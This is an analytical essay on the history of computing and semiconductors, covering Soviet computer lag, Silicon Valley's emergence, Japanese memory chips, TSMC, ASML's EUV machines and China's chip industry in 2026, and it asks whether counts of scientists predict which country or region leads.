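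The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) dates the first Ryad prototypes to 1971 and the start of production to 1972, whereas IBM had been producing the System/360 since the mid-1960s. The CIA estimated that Soviet general-purpose computers were about seven years behind Western ones in the mid-1970s. It expected the gap to grow, so that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. The lag was shorter for some chips. The American company Intel introduced its 8080 processor in 1974, and the Soviet version came out in the late 1970s. But copying a chip did not mean that Soviet factories could make it as cheaply or reliably as Intel could.

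Japan also started late, and it had lost some of its best people in the field. But by 1973 its weather agency had a Hitachi computer that Yang rates at about 4.5 million operations a second. The fastest of the first three Soviet Ryad models, which went into production around 1974, had a planned speed of half a million. The difference is large, though the ratings are not strictly comparable and the Ryad was meant for general work rather than weather forecasting.

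### Why Soviet computers fell behind

Copying IBM cannot have been the original cause of the Soviet lag, because Keldysh's warnings and the first plans to copy came at about the same time. But it may have made the lag permanent, since anyone who waits for a competitor's design before starting work will always be late. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) concludes that leading scientists had proposed other options and that the government ignored them. Nobody knows whether those would have worked better. One attraction of copying was access to IBM's large stock of existing programs.

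Poor components are the best-supported explanation. Before 1969, Soviet and East German engineers had already used the System/360's design in their own computers, and the CIA says these efforts failed because the available components and circuits were not good enough. The designers were often capable. One East German Ryad model combined features that no single IBM machine had and ran an unmodified IBM operating system.

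Planning made the problem worse. Ministries pursued their own projects, which helps explain why the models were incompatible. Parts often arrived late or not at all. An earlier CIA report, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, found the programme at least three years behind schedule.

Weak civilian demand is a less convincing explanation if it means that nobody needed computers, since the same report describes the country's data-processing needs as enormous. But Soviet customers had little power to insist on better products. The CIA found that they still did not get Western-quality maintenance and software support, which an American customer could have obtained by switching suppliers.

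Secrecy probably did more damage by hindering cooperation within the Soviet Union than by limiting exchange with other countries. The Ryad engineers had plenty of published and confidential information about IBM's designs, which the CIA thought helped them more than the IBM machines they obtained. Bodrova and colleagues point instead to poor cooperation between the civilian and military sectors and between researchers and factories. Secrecy made such cooperation harder, though rivalry between ministries would have hindered it anyway.

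Western governments also restricted sales of computers and chipmaking equipment to the Soviet bloc. Sweden's experience suggests that such restrictions are not decisive on their own, because Sweden built a world-class computer within about five years of being refused one. But Sweden needed only one machine, and American experts helped its engineers. The Soviet Union needed thousands, and could not freely buy the tools to make their parts. The restrictions therefore probably lengthened the lag without having caused it. (Yang compares Sweden's response with China's development of its own AI chips under present-day American export controls.)

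### The bomb and the space programme

Some of these explanations would also predict failure in nuclear weapons and space flight, where the Soviet Union did very well. It tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the US, with help from spies including Klaus Fuchs, a refugee from Germany who had worked at Los Alamos. It launched the first artificial satellite in October 1957, and in April 1961 Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Soviet scientists were able to work at the frontier, and central planning could produce advanced technology.

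The government gave these projects first claim on people, materials and factories. It also called the new computer factories "especially important", but then cut their funding. Soviet industry was also much better at making a small number of products at any cost than at mass-producing reliable, affordable ones. A space programme needs only a few rockets, so engineers can test every part and throw away the bad ones. A computer industry has to make thousands of reliable machines from ordinary parts, at a price customers can afford.

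The Soviet Union put the first person in space, Yuri Gagarin, with a smaller economy than the US. The difference in how much priority the two governments gave spaceflight is enough to explain this, and there is no good count of rocket engineers in the two countries to test whether talent decided it. The US took the lead later in the 1960s, after its own government had made the Moon a priority.

### The mathematicians who left

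The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 allowed its mathematicians to move to countries with better equipment and more money. Borjas and Doran found that 1,051 of them, about 9 percent, emigrated, including 336 who went to the US. Between 1992 and 2008, the average émigré in the US published 20 more papers and received 143 more citations than the average American mathematician.

American mathematics as a whole gained surprisingly little. Borjas and Doran compared Americans who worked on the same subjects as the Soviets with other American mathematicians. Those who shared the Soviets' subjects became less productive after the émigrés arrived. They were less likely to write a highly influential paper and more likely to move to a weaker university or stop publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no sign of a large increase in total output.

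Moser and colleagues found the opposite for the German chemists who fled to the US in the 1930s, whose arrival drew new American inventors into their fields. The most likely reason for the difference is that universities had a limited number of jobs for mathematicians. In 1991, 12 percent of people with new American doctorates in mathematics were unemployed. But a chemist who finds a useful new compound can create work for other chemists.

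Comparing fields in this way would miss any benefit the émigrés brought to mathematics as a whole, and counting papers misses some of what they knew. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had spent 20 years on a problem that no American he asked could solve, and then found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that more top people always means proportionately more discoveries, because if the number of posts stays the same, some of the newcomers will replace people who were already there.

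### What a count of scientists would have predicted

Norway had trained or inspired many of the leading theorists of weather prediction before computers arrived, but by 1946 the US employed more of the people who would make computer forecasting work. A count of where these people worked would have correctly predicted that the first computer forecasts would be made in the US, although another country started the first routine service a few months before the US did. The US also had more money and most of the world's computers, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of talent alone. Japan is a more informative case because it had a strong research group nine years before it had operational computer forecasts, and the lack of a computer held it back for much of that time.

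In computing, emergence means industrial leadership. The US had more mathematicians than the Soviet Union, but it also had more capital, better components and companies that competed for customers. Counting mathematicians would have correctly predicted that the US would lead, but would have greatly underestimated its lead. The Soviet Union had about 40 percent as many publishing mathematicians as the US, but by Keldysh's figures it was making less than 5 percent as many computers.

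## Semiconductors in the United States

Soviet computers fell behind largely because their components were poor. American components were much better and came from three inventions. The transistor (1947) is a small electronic switch and amplifier made from a semiconductor, a material such as silicon that conducts electricity only under certain conditions. The integrated circuit (1958–59), or chip, combines many transistors in one piece of material. The microprocessor (1971) puts a computer's central processor on a single chip.

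Regions within the US are easier to compare than countries because they shared the same armed forces, immigration law and patent system. New Jersey had Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T and probably the best industrial laboratory in the world. Boston had Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Yet the semiconductor industry concentrated around Palo Alto, California, in what became Silicon Valley, where nobody made transistors before 1955.

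### Where the inventions and the firms were

John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley developed the transistor at AT&T's Bell Labs and shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in physics for it. Klepper (2009), in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, explains that government antitrust pressure led AT&T to license its patents freely, share its know-how, and agree to make transistors only for its own use and for the government. This left the commercial market to other firms.

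At first, most American transistor makers were on the East Coast. In the late 1950s, about 40 percent were in the New York area, which includes northern New Jersey, and about 15 percent each were around Boston and Los Angeles. Silicon Valley had no more than 8 percent through 1960. For the first ten years, where physicists worked would have predicted the industry's location quite well.

*Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) credits the idea of the integrated circuit to G. W. A. Dummer of Britain's Royal Radar Establishment, who proposed in 1952 that a whole circuit could be a solid block with no connecting wires. Jack Kilby built the first working one at Texas Instruments in Dallas in 1958. Kilby had no doctorate and would not have been on any list of top scientists in the 1950s, though he won a Nobel Prize in 2000.

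Kilby made his circuits by hand, but Robert Noyce, at Fairchild Semiconductor in California, saw how to manufacture them. Fairchild had just developed the planar process, which forms transistors in the flat surface of a silicon wafer under a protective layer of oxide. Noyce realised that the same process could also connect the transistors, and filed for a patent in July 1959.

By 1971, when Intel introduced the microprocessor, the industry's centre was moving to California. Noyce and his colleague Gordon Moore had left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel. In 1975 five of the ten largest American semiconductor producers were in Silicon Valley, and companies there produced 43 percent of the industry's output. In 1980 they produced 48 percent, although only about a fifth of the firms that made integrated circuits were in the area.

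### Shockley's laboratory and Fairchild

Shockley brought the transistor to Silicon Valley. He left Bell Labs in 1955 and opened a laboratory in Mountain View, near Palo Alto, with money from the Californian instrument maker Arnold Beckman. He had grown up in Palo Alto, where his mother still lived. Frederick Terman of Stanford University, who wanted more electronics companies near the campus, also encouraged him to come.

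Few of Shockley's old colleagues wanted to follow him, so he recruited young scientists and engineers from elsewhere. Noyce had a doctorate from MIT and was working in Philadelphia. Moore came from a laboratory in Maryland. Jean Hoerni, who later invented the planar process, was a Swiss physicist, and Eugene Kleiner was a Vienna-born engineer from AT&T's manufacturing company. Shockley chose his staff very well but managed them very badly. He distrusted them and put the laboratory's effort into a difficult new kind of diode when many of them wanted to make silicon transistors.

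Eight of them resigned in 1957. They had hoped that some company would hire them as a group, but Arthur Rock, a New York banker, suggested that they start their own. After many refusals, Rock and a colleague persuaded Fairchild Camera and Instrument, a military contractor on Long Island, to finance the new company. Fairchild Semiconductor was set up near Palo Alto, where the eight lived. Two years later the parent company bought out the founders' shares, which gave them less reason to stay.

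Klepper traces 91 semiconductor spin-offs, which he defines as companies whose founders had worked for another firm in the same industry, and attributes 24 of them to Fairchild. Intel was one, and Fairchild's spin-offs produced others in turn. Four of these companies, Intel, National, Signetics and AMD, together had 32 percent of the market in 1980. Fairchild had 7 percent that year and had never had more than 13, so the new firms did much more than take Fairchild's customers.

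### Spin-offs, networks and the law on changing jobs

Klepper argues that successful firms train the founders of other successful firms, and that founders usually stay where they already live. If so, a region can become dominant because one very good company happened to start there, even if it has no other advantage. Among the larger chip companies whose history he could trace, 53 of the 56 in Silicon Valley were spin-offs, compared with 15 of the 36 elsewhere.

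He also tested whether being in Silicon Valley helped a firm survive. Spin-offs from the 20 largest producers were 84 percent less likely than other firms to stop making integrated circuits in any given year. After he allowed for this, firms in Silicon Valley survived about as well as firms elsewhere. When they entered the industry, 92 percent of Silicon Valley firms made the type of chip that eventually dominated, compared with 47 percent of other firms. Only 13 percent of the firms that began with another type ever switched to it.

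This is good evidence that a firm's origins mattered, but it does not show that the region had no effect. Few firms in Silicon Valley were not spin-offs, so Klepper had little to compare the spin-offs with. He also found that companies there produced spin-offs at about five times the rate of comparable companies elsewhere, or a little over twice the rate excluding Fairchild. His theory does not predict this difference, so something else was making it easier or more attractive for people in Silicon Valley to leave and start a company.

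AnnaLee Saxenian's book *Regional Advantage* (1994) compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, the highway around Boston where many electronics companies had settled. According to a summary by Urbanophile, a blog about cities, she found that Boston's companies were hierarchical, self-sufficient and slow to make decisions, and that changing jobs there was hard. In Silicon Valley, people changed employers often and talked to engineers at other firms, so ideas spread quickly.

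Saxenian's account fits the high rate of spin-offs, but it better explains why Silicon Valley kept growing than why it started, because there was hardly a network of chip firms to join in 1957. She also compared only two regions, which differed in many other ways.

Differences in state law may be another reason. A non-compete agreement forbids an employee to join or start a competitor for some time after leaving. California's courts have refused to enforce most of these agreements since the 19th century, while courts in Massachusetts and Texas would often enforce reasonable ones. Klepper raises this difference as a possible reason why Dallas did not become Silicon Valley. Texas Instruments was at least as innovative as Fairchild and consistently had a larger market share, but it produced far fewer spin-offs, which is hard to explain with a theory that relies only on having one outstanding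 company.

California law alone does not explain why Silicon Valley became the centre of the industry, because Los Angeles had the same law and, in the late 1950s, many more transistor firms. The most plausible explanation is that Fairchild provided people who knew how to make the best chips and the law let them leave. Neither would have been enough alone. It is hard to say how much a more open culture added, because the freedom to change jobs probably helped create it.

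### The armed forces and NASA as first customers

Early integrated circuits were expensive, and many commercial buyers did not trust them. Slomovic notes that IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm in 1960, decided against using them in its System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the prototype of the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. NASA and the Air Force needed small, light and reliable electronics and could pay high prices.

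According to the journal American Affairs, the Defense Department and NASA were almost the only customers for integrated circuits in the first four years of production. An article reposted in an online forum thread, *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy*, says that the government bought all of them in 1962 and 72 percent in 1965. The thread is a weak source for the exact percentages, but they are consistent with the journal's account. Slomovic has better figures for semiconductors of all kinds, including single transistors:

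| | Total shipments ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 40 | 38% |
| 1960 | 542 | 48% |
| 1965 | 884 | 28% |
| 1970 | 1,337 | 21% |
| 1973 | 3,458 | 6% |

The government's share fell because commercial sales grew so fast. It was still buying more in dollars in 1970 than in 1960.

The government was more useful as a customer than as a planner of research. Brock's *An Existential Entrepreneur* describes a long military effort to make electronics smaller, cheaper and more reliable. But the Army spent $26 million on a rival approach to miniaturisation, and the Air Force and Navy had their own approaches. Slomovic writes that the integrated circuit did not fit into any of these programmes. Kilby knew of the government's interest but built his first circuit without its funding. The Air Force then gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to develop it.

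Government demand helps explain why the US led other countries, but not why Silicon Valley led other regions. The Apollo computer needed 200,000 Fairchild circuits, according to the Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success*, but an MIT laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, designed it. The engineers who best understood what the new chips could do were therefore in the Boston area, and they ordered the chips from California. Texas Instruments, in Dallas, got much of the work for the Minuteman missile, which the museum says had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user of integrated circuits by 1965. Dallas therefore had as good a customer as Silicon Valley did.

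### Venture capital

A new chip company needs expensive equipment long before it has anything to sell, and banks rarely lend to a firm with no income and little property. A venture capital firm buys part of the company instead. It raises a fund from investors such as pension funds and universities, usually for about ten years, and invests the money in many young companies. Most of these companies fail or return little, so the fund depends on a few very large successes. The fund's managers usually sit on the companies' boards, help the companies hire, and take a share of the fund's profits, often about a fifth.

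Modern venture capital began in Boston, where the American Research and Development Corporation was founded in 1946. In 1957 it invested $70,000 in the computer maker Digital Equipment, a stake that was eventually worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Fairchild's money came from an established company in New York. A local supply of venture capital therefore cannot have started Silicon Valley. It became important later, partly because of Fairchild. Rock moved to California in 1961 and raised the money for Intel in 1968, and Kleiner co-founded one of the best-known venture capital firms in 1972.

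*Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (Kortum and Lerner, 2000) estimates how much venture capital adds to invention, using patenting in 20 American industries over three decades. Investors might put money into industries that are about to produce many inventions anyway, which would make venture capital look more effective than it is. Kortum and Lerner addressed this partly by using a 1979 policy change, in which the government made it easier for pension funds to invest in venture capital. The change increased the amount of venture capital available for reasons unrelated to any new technology.

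One study found that venture capital was less than 3 percent as large as companies' research spending between 1983 and 1992 but may have accounted for 8 percent of industrial innovations. This would mean that a dollar of venture capital produced about three times as many patented inventions as a dollar of ordinary corporate research. The estimate is uncertain, since an earlier version of the study, summarised in NBER's *Venture Capital Spurs Innovation*, put the share at 15 percent. Both figures cover years when Silicon Valley already led the semiconductor industry.

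The finding still matters for talent counts because it suggests that the same engineers can produce more with a different kind of funding. But it probably does not apply to every technology. Lerner and Nanda point out in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* that only a very narrow band of innovations suits venture capital investors.

### Why the same inventor may produce more in a cluster

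Working near others in the same field could help an inventor in several ways. People who meet often tell each other what has worked and what has failed. A specialist with an unusual skill is more likely to find a suitable job if there are fifty possible employers nearby instead of two. Suppliers of specialised equipment also have a reason to set up where they have many customers. If these advantages are large, predicting what a country's inventors will invent requires knowing how close together they work as well as how many there are.

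American inventors are geographically concentrated. Moretti (2021) found in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* that the ten largest clusters had 69 percent of US inventors in computer science, 77 percent in semiconductors and 59 percent in biology and chemistry. In 2007, the San Francisco Bay Area, which includes Silicon Valley, had about a quarter of US inventors in computer science and semiconductors.

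Moretti used patents filed between 1971 and 2007 to follow 109,846 top inventors, the top 10 percent by number of patents. He compared each inventor's output in years when the local cluster was larger or smaller. A 1 percent larger cluster was associated with about 0.066 percent more patents per inventor, so a cluster twice as large was associated with nearly 5 percent more. A computer scientist who moved from the median cluster, in Gainesville, Florida, to one at the 75th percentile, in Richmond, Virginia, would be expected to produce 12 percent more patents. Inventors who moved to larger clusters also cited more prior patents, especially local ones, which suggests they were learning from the people around them.

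He also looked for a case where a cluster shrank for reasons unrelated to the rest of the local economy. In 1996 the film maker Kodak employed about half of all the inventors in Rochester, New York. Digital photography then destroyed the market for film, and the number of Kodak inventors there fell from 1,254 in 1997 to 204 in 2007. The whole Rochester cluster shrank by about half. Moretti left out everyone at Kodak and everyone who worked on photography, and followed the other inventors who had been in Rochester in 1996. By 2007 their output had fallen by about 19 percent relative to similar inventors in other cities. (He gives 20.6 percent, which is the difference in logarithms.)

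The test is clever, but the result is suspiciously large, because Moretti's own general estimate implies that losing half of a cluster should reduce the remaining inventors' output by only about 4 percent. Kodak's collapse may also have hurt Rochester in other ways, for example by taking business from local suppliers, and these effects are impossible to separate with only one city.

The general estimate has more serious problems. Wiebe (2026) checked Moretti's data and code in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors: Comment*. One of Moretti's tests was meant to show that inventors' output rose only after they moved to a larger cluster, but it did not use the change in cluster size that came from moving. When Wiebe corrected this, he found no effect. Another test was meant to rule out local causes, such as subsidies, that might attract inventors and also raise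 their output. It contained a coding error, and the corrected result was not statistically significant. Moretti's study therefore no longer shows that clusters raise inventors' output, although they may still do so, since the null result in the first test could also come from moves recorded wrongly in the data.

Wiebe also found in an appendix that patents from larger clusters receive fewer citations each, so some of the extra patents may be minor ones that companies file for use in lawsuits. His blog post *Moretti replication published in AER* lists ten problems, none of which concerns the Kodak comparison.

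Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, provide separate evidence that top inventors help the people around them. Some top inventors move because of differences in state income tax, which have little to do with how promising the destination is. Murata and Nakajima used these differences to predict where inventors would go, and found that one additional top inventor raised patenting by local inventors by 6 percent. The increase was 4 percent among local inventors who neither worked for the newcomer's organisation nor had invented anything with the newcomer. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because the 6 percent figure cannot hold everywhere. One area gained 81 top inventors in a single year, and 81 compounded increases of 6 percent would multiply its patents by more than a hundred.

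Even if Moretti's estimate is entirely causal, it only slightly changes a forecast based on headcount. Suppose each inventor's output is proportional to N^0.066, where N is the number of inventors in the cluster. Ten thousand inventors in one city would then produce 16 percent more than the same people spread evenly over ten cities. But a country with 4,000 inventors in ten equal clusters would still produce 3.8 times as much as a country with 1,000 in a single cluster, compared with four times as much if cluster size had no effect.

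These patent counts probably understate how much clustering matters for industrial leadership, because they do not measure whether an engineer with a good idea can find colleagues, money and a first customer within a few months. In Silicon Valley, that often determined whether an idea became a company.

### Counting physicists in 1955

No good count of semiconductor scientists by region exists for the years before the industry began, but the regional ranking is fairly clear. In 1955 New Jersey employed many more of the leading ones than the Palo Alto area did, and Boston had trained more, including Shockley and Noyce, who both earned doctorates at MIT.

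New Jersey led in inventing the transistor. Texas and California share credit for the integrated circuit, and California led in developing the microprocessor. The New York area led the industry at first, and Silicon Valley led it by the mid-1970s, before much of the world's chip making moved to Asia.

Boston had venture capital first, and government orders went to several regions, so neither explains why Silicon Valley overtook the others. Immigrants were important at Fairchild and Intel, but they could have settled in any of these places. Silicon Valley had Fairchild, a law that let its employees leave, and, later, a growing number of investors and specialists drawn by the earlier companies. It also didn't have to compete with AT&T, which might have been New Jersey's strongest contender but had agreed to stay out of the commercial market.

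The strong version of the talent claim therefore fails for regions. Talent still mattered a great deal, because Shockley's recruits were exceptional and the industry followed them. But there were only a few of them, and most had arrived within the previous two years, so even an accurate regional headcount in 1955 would have missed them. National counts should go out of date more slowly, because moving between countries is much harder than moving from New Jersey to California. A count of top scientists by country would probably have pointed to the US, but so would a comparison of countries' money or missiles.

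## Semiconductors in Japan, Taiwan, the Netherlands and China

In this section, emergence means industrial leadership. In 1975 American companies led nearly every branch of the chip industry. Since then, Japan and later South Korea have taken the lead in memory chips, Taiwan in manufacturing the most advanced processors, and the Netherlands in the machines that print circuits onto silicon. These market shares have moved much faster than a country's stock of top scientists, which changes slowly because it takes more than twenty years to raise and train one.

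### Japan's memory chips

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) holds the data that a computer is working on. Intel introduced the first successful DRAM chip in 1970. DRAM chips from different makers do the same job, so customers compare them on price and reliability. The company that mass-produces the next generation first and with the fewest defects usually wins.

Japan had more talent for semiconductors than the US by some measures and less by others. By 1980 Japan had won three Nobel Prizes in science and the US more than a hundred. But in the first international mathematics study, in 1964, Japanese 13-year-olds came near the top and Americans near the bottom. Those children were in their late twenties when Japan moved ahead in memory chips. By then Japanese universities awarded more electrical engineering degrees a year than American ones, although Japan had half the population.

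Between 1976 and 1980, Japan's government and five companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) spent about 70 billion yen, about two fifths of it from the government, on joint research into very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the packing of many thousands of transistors onto one chip. Around 100 researchers from the rival companies shared a laboratory, where they worked mostly on manufacturing methods that all the companies would need. Each company then designed its own chips. The programme also helped the camera makers Nikon and Canon build machines for printing circuits. Until then, Japanese chip makers had bought most of these machines from the US.

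Customers soon saw the results. In 1980 Richard Anderson, a manager at the American computer maker Hewlett-Packard, reported tests of memory chips from three Japanese and three American suppliers. No Japanese supplier had a failure rate above 0.02 percent in the first thousand hours of use. The American suppliers' rates ranged from 0.09 to 0.26 percent. Engineers in both countries understood the same physics, so the difference probably came from how carefully the companies ran their factories.

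Japanese companies also had cheaper and more patient capital. They belonged to large groups and borrowed from banks with long-standing ties to them, while American chip makers faced interest rates well above 10 percent in the early 1980s. When demand collapsed in 1985, the Japanese companies kept building factories, and Intel and most other American producers gave up DRAM. Patient lenders are well suited to financing improvements to a known product in ever more expensive factories. That is a different task from invention, which Buera and colleagues found had no link to bank lending.

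Japan's share of the DRAM market rose from less than a third in the late 1970s to about three quarters in the mid-1980s. By 1988 it had about half of world semiconductor sales. Samsung, a Korean company, became the largest DRAM maker in 1992, and Japan's share of world semiconductor sales fell to about a tenth by 2019.

Several things went wrong for Japanese chipmakers at about the same time. The yen nearly doubled in value against the dollar between 1985 and 1988, and a 1986 trade agreement with the US set minimum prices for Japanese chips, which helped Korean competitors. Japanese firms kept building memory durable enough for mainframe computers when the fastest-growing market was cheap personal computers. After share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s, their long-term funding ran out, while Samsung kept investing through slumps as the Japanese had done before it. It is hard to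 say how much each contributed, but none of them involved a loss of scientists. Japanese researchers have won about twenty science Nobels since 2000, compared with five before, though most of the recent ones were for work done decades earlier.

For a few years Japan, with half of America's population, overtook the United States in semiconductors, one of the most demanding industries of the time. The weak version of the talent claim would predict this, which complicates the reply under Barnard's forecast that treated Japan's failure to lead as a counterexample to talent counts. But Japan then lost the lead with the same population and much the same schools. Because these hardly changed between 1975 and 2005, they cannot explain both the rise and the fall. Talent seems to have let Japan lead while finance, exchange rates and the product suited its companies, but it didn't protect them when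 those conditions changed. The lead in memory also didn't carry over to microprocessors, where Intel stayed ahead, or to software.

### Taiwan's factory for other companies' designs

Taiwan started its chip industry with technology that was slightly out of date. In 1976 a state laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute, licensed a chip-making process from the American company RCA, and about 40 Taiwanese engineers went to the US to learn it. The idea came from Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese-born engineer who had spent his career at RCA. Taiwan's pilot factory opened in 1977 and soon had a higher yield (the share of chips that work) than RCA's.

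In 1985 the institute hired Morris Chang, who had never lived in Taiwan, as its president. Chang grew up in mainland China and Hong Kong, moved to the US at 18, and twice failed the qualifying examination for a doctorate at MIT. He then spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, where he became known for raising yields. He would not have been on a list of top scientists in 1955, and a count of employed talent by country in 1980 would have included him in the US total.

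Two years later Chang founded the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The government supplied about 48 percent of the capital, the Dutch electronics company Philips about 28 percent, and Taiwanese investors the rest, some of them under government pressure. Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest. Most chip companies at the time designed and manufactured their own products, but TSMC would only manufacture chips for other companies and would never compete with them.

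This let engineers start a chip company without a factory, as Nvidia's founders did in 1993. It also gave TSMC a growing advantage, because every customer's orders helped pay for the next factory and its engineers learned more from every batch about what goes wrong. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* notes that TSMC began making chips at "7 nm" in 2018 and now makes them at "2 nm". (These labels once gave the size of part of a transistor in nanometres, or billionths of a metre, but now just name successive generations.) TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins an AI processor to its memory. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates that a single firm does close to 90 percent of it.

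Taiwan's schools are excellent, and TSMC could not have succeeded without thousands of good engineers. But Hong Kong, with about a third of Taiwan's population, had equally good scores in Hsu's data and never developed a large chip industry.

### The only maker of EUV machines

Lithography uses light to print a circuit's pattern onto a silicon wafer. Finer patterns require light of a shorter wavelength. Most machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the best of these are immersion machines, which put a thin layer of water over the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth that of the light in immersion machines. Air and glass absorb it, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by hitting molten tin 50,000 times a second and heating it to about 200,000 °C.

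Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Philips and another Dutch firm founded it in 1984, when Nikon and Canon were taking the lithography market from American companies. Much of the early EUV research took place in American national laboratories. In 1997 Intel and others formed a consortium to develop the technology, and ASML joined in 1999. American officials were wary of sharing the work with Nikon or Canon but accepted a Dutch partner. So the US did much of the science but ended up without a company to sell the machines, and ASML bought the last large American lithography maker in 2001.

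ASML built its first working EUV prototype that year, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The first commercial chips made with EUV came in 2019, after billions of euros of spending. ASML tried xenon as the light source before changing to tin. Intel, Samsung and TSMC, its three largest customers, invested in the company to keep the work going. Each machine has more than 100,000 components from 5,100 suppliers. The mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany, which takes months to make them, and the light source comes from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013.

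ASML's lead rests on know-how that it and its suppliers built up over decades, much of which is hard to write down. Experience matters so much in this industry partly because errors multiply. If a chip needs 1,000 manufacturing steps and each goes right 99.9 percent of the time, only about 37 percent of the chips will work (0.999^1000). If each step goes right 99.99 percent of the time, about 90 percent will. Engineers gain those last fractions of a percent by running wafers and working out which of many machines caused a defect. The AI Futures Project quotes a TSMC director calling his company and ASML "one team".

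A headcount of scientists doesn't capture this know-how. It reflects ability or degrees, so a brilliant physicist who has never worked on an EUV machine counts the same as one who has aligned its mirrors for fifteen years. People can still take their know-how to another country. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, seven industry experts rated people with technical know-how as China's most important bottleneck in chip-making equipment. Talent therefore matters a great deal here, but in the sense of experience with particular machines.

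### China's chip making in late 2026

SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, runs the country's most advanced process in volume production, N+3. Two laboratories have taken apart a phone processor made with it, Huawei's Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, call N+3 a third-generation 7 nm process and compare it with TSMC's N6. James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, gives the two similar densities, 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found N+3 well short of the 5 nm processes at TSMC and Samsung. TSMC had N6 in production by 2020, so SMIC was about five years behind on density when the Kirin 9030 came out in late 2025.

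SMIC is further behind on cost and energy use. Without EUV, it has to print its finest layers in several passes with immersion DUV machines, and each pass adds expense and a chance of misalignment. American Affairs reports that pushing the machines this far often gives low and inconsistent yields. Ahmad and Wagner found that one of Apple's low-power processor cores does 20 percent more work than the Kirin's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5, which is more than five times as much work per watt. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core design rather than SMIC's process.

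Huawei is also trying to get round the limits of the process. According to TechNode (2026), its newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, stacks two layers of circuits to fit in more transistors without finer printing. Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* reports that the company has shipped over 100 million products with these chips since 2023.

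Chinese memory makers are growing even faster. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the DRAM maker CXMT had revenue of $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, seven times as much as a year before. A worldwide shortage had raised prices, so output grew much less than revenue. SMIC's revenue in the same quarter was a record $3.19 billion, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be about a tenth of TSMC's in 2025.

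The factories still depend on foreign equipment, above all for lithography. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) gives these figures for 2025:

| Type of equipment | Domestic share of Chinese purchases |
|---|---|
| All types | 35% |
| Etching and thin-film deposition | over 40% |
| Measurement and inspection | 25% |
| Lithography | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |

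The overall share was only about 10 percent three years earlier. Chip makers adding factory capacity in China must now get at least half of the equipment for it from Chinese suppliers. One of these suppliers, Naura, has become the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment. But China still relies on ASML machines it has already imported to make every one of its advanced chips. A bill before the US Congress would ban ASML from even servicing those machines at the main Chinese chip makers.

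China now builds its own immersion machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) describes this as mass production, led by a state-owned company in Shanghai, but this amounts to only about five machines in 2026, which customers will use for testing. ASML delivers about 130 immersion machines a year. The Chinese company plans to build 20 in 2027, though many of its critical parts come from Japan, and late deliveries have already slowed it down.

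China has a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Reuters reports that it has produced EUV light since early 2025 but no working chips. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it with parts from old ASML machines and from Nikon and Canon. Its main weakness is its mirrors. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the startup Langdao Silex separately showed a 15-watt EUV light source in October 2026. The sources in ASML's production machines deliver about 600 watts.

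### How fast Chinese engineers can catch up

On an optimistic reading, China will close the gap with time because it has so many engineers and so much money to employ them. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the EUV programme, and the third round of the state's main chip fund, worth about $48 billion, has lithography among its targets. Recruits from abroad have received signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. Chinese engineers also already know which approach works, so they don't need to repeat ASML's experiment with xenon. They can use AI to write software and run simulations, which ASML could not do in the 2000s. The rapid growth in Chinese etching and deposition equipment suggests that a country can catch up when it puts enough people and customers behind the effort.

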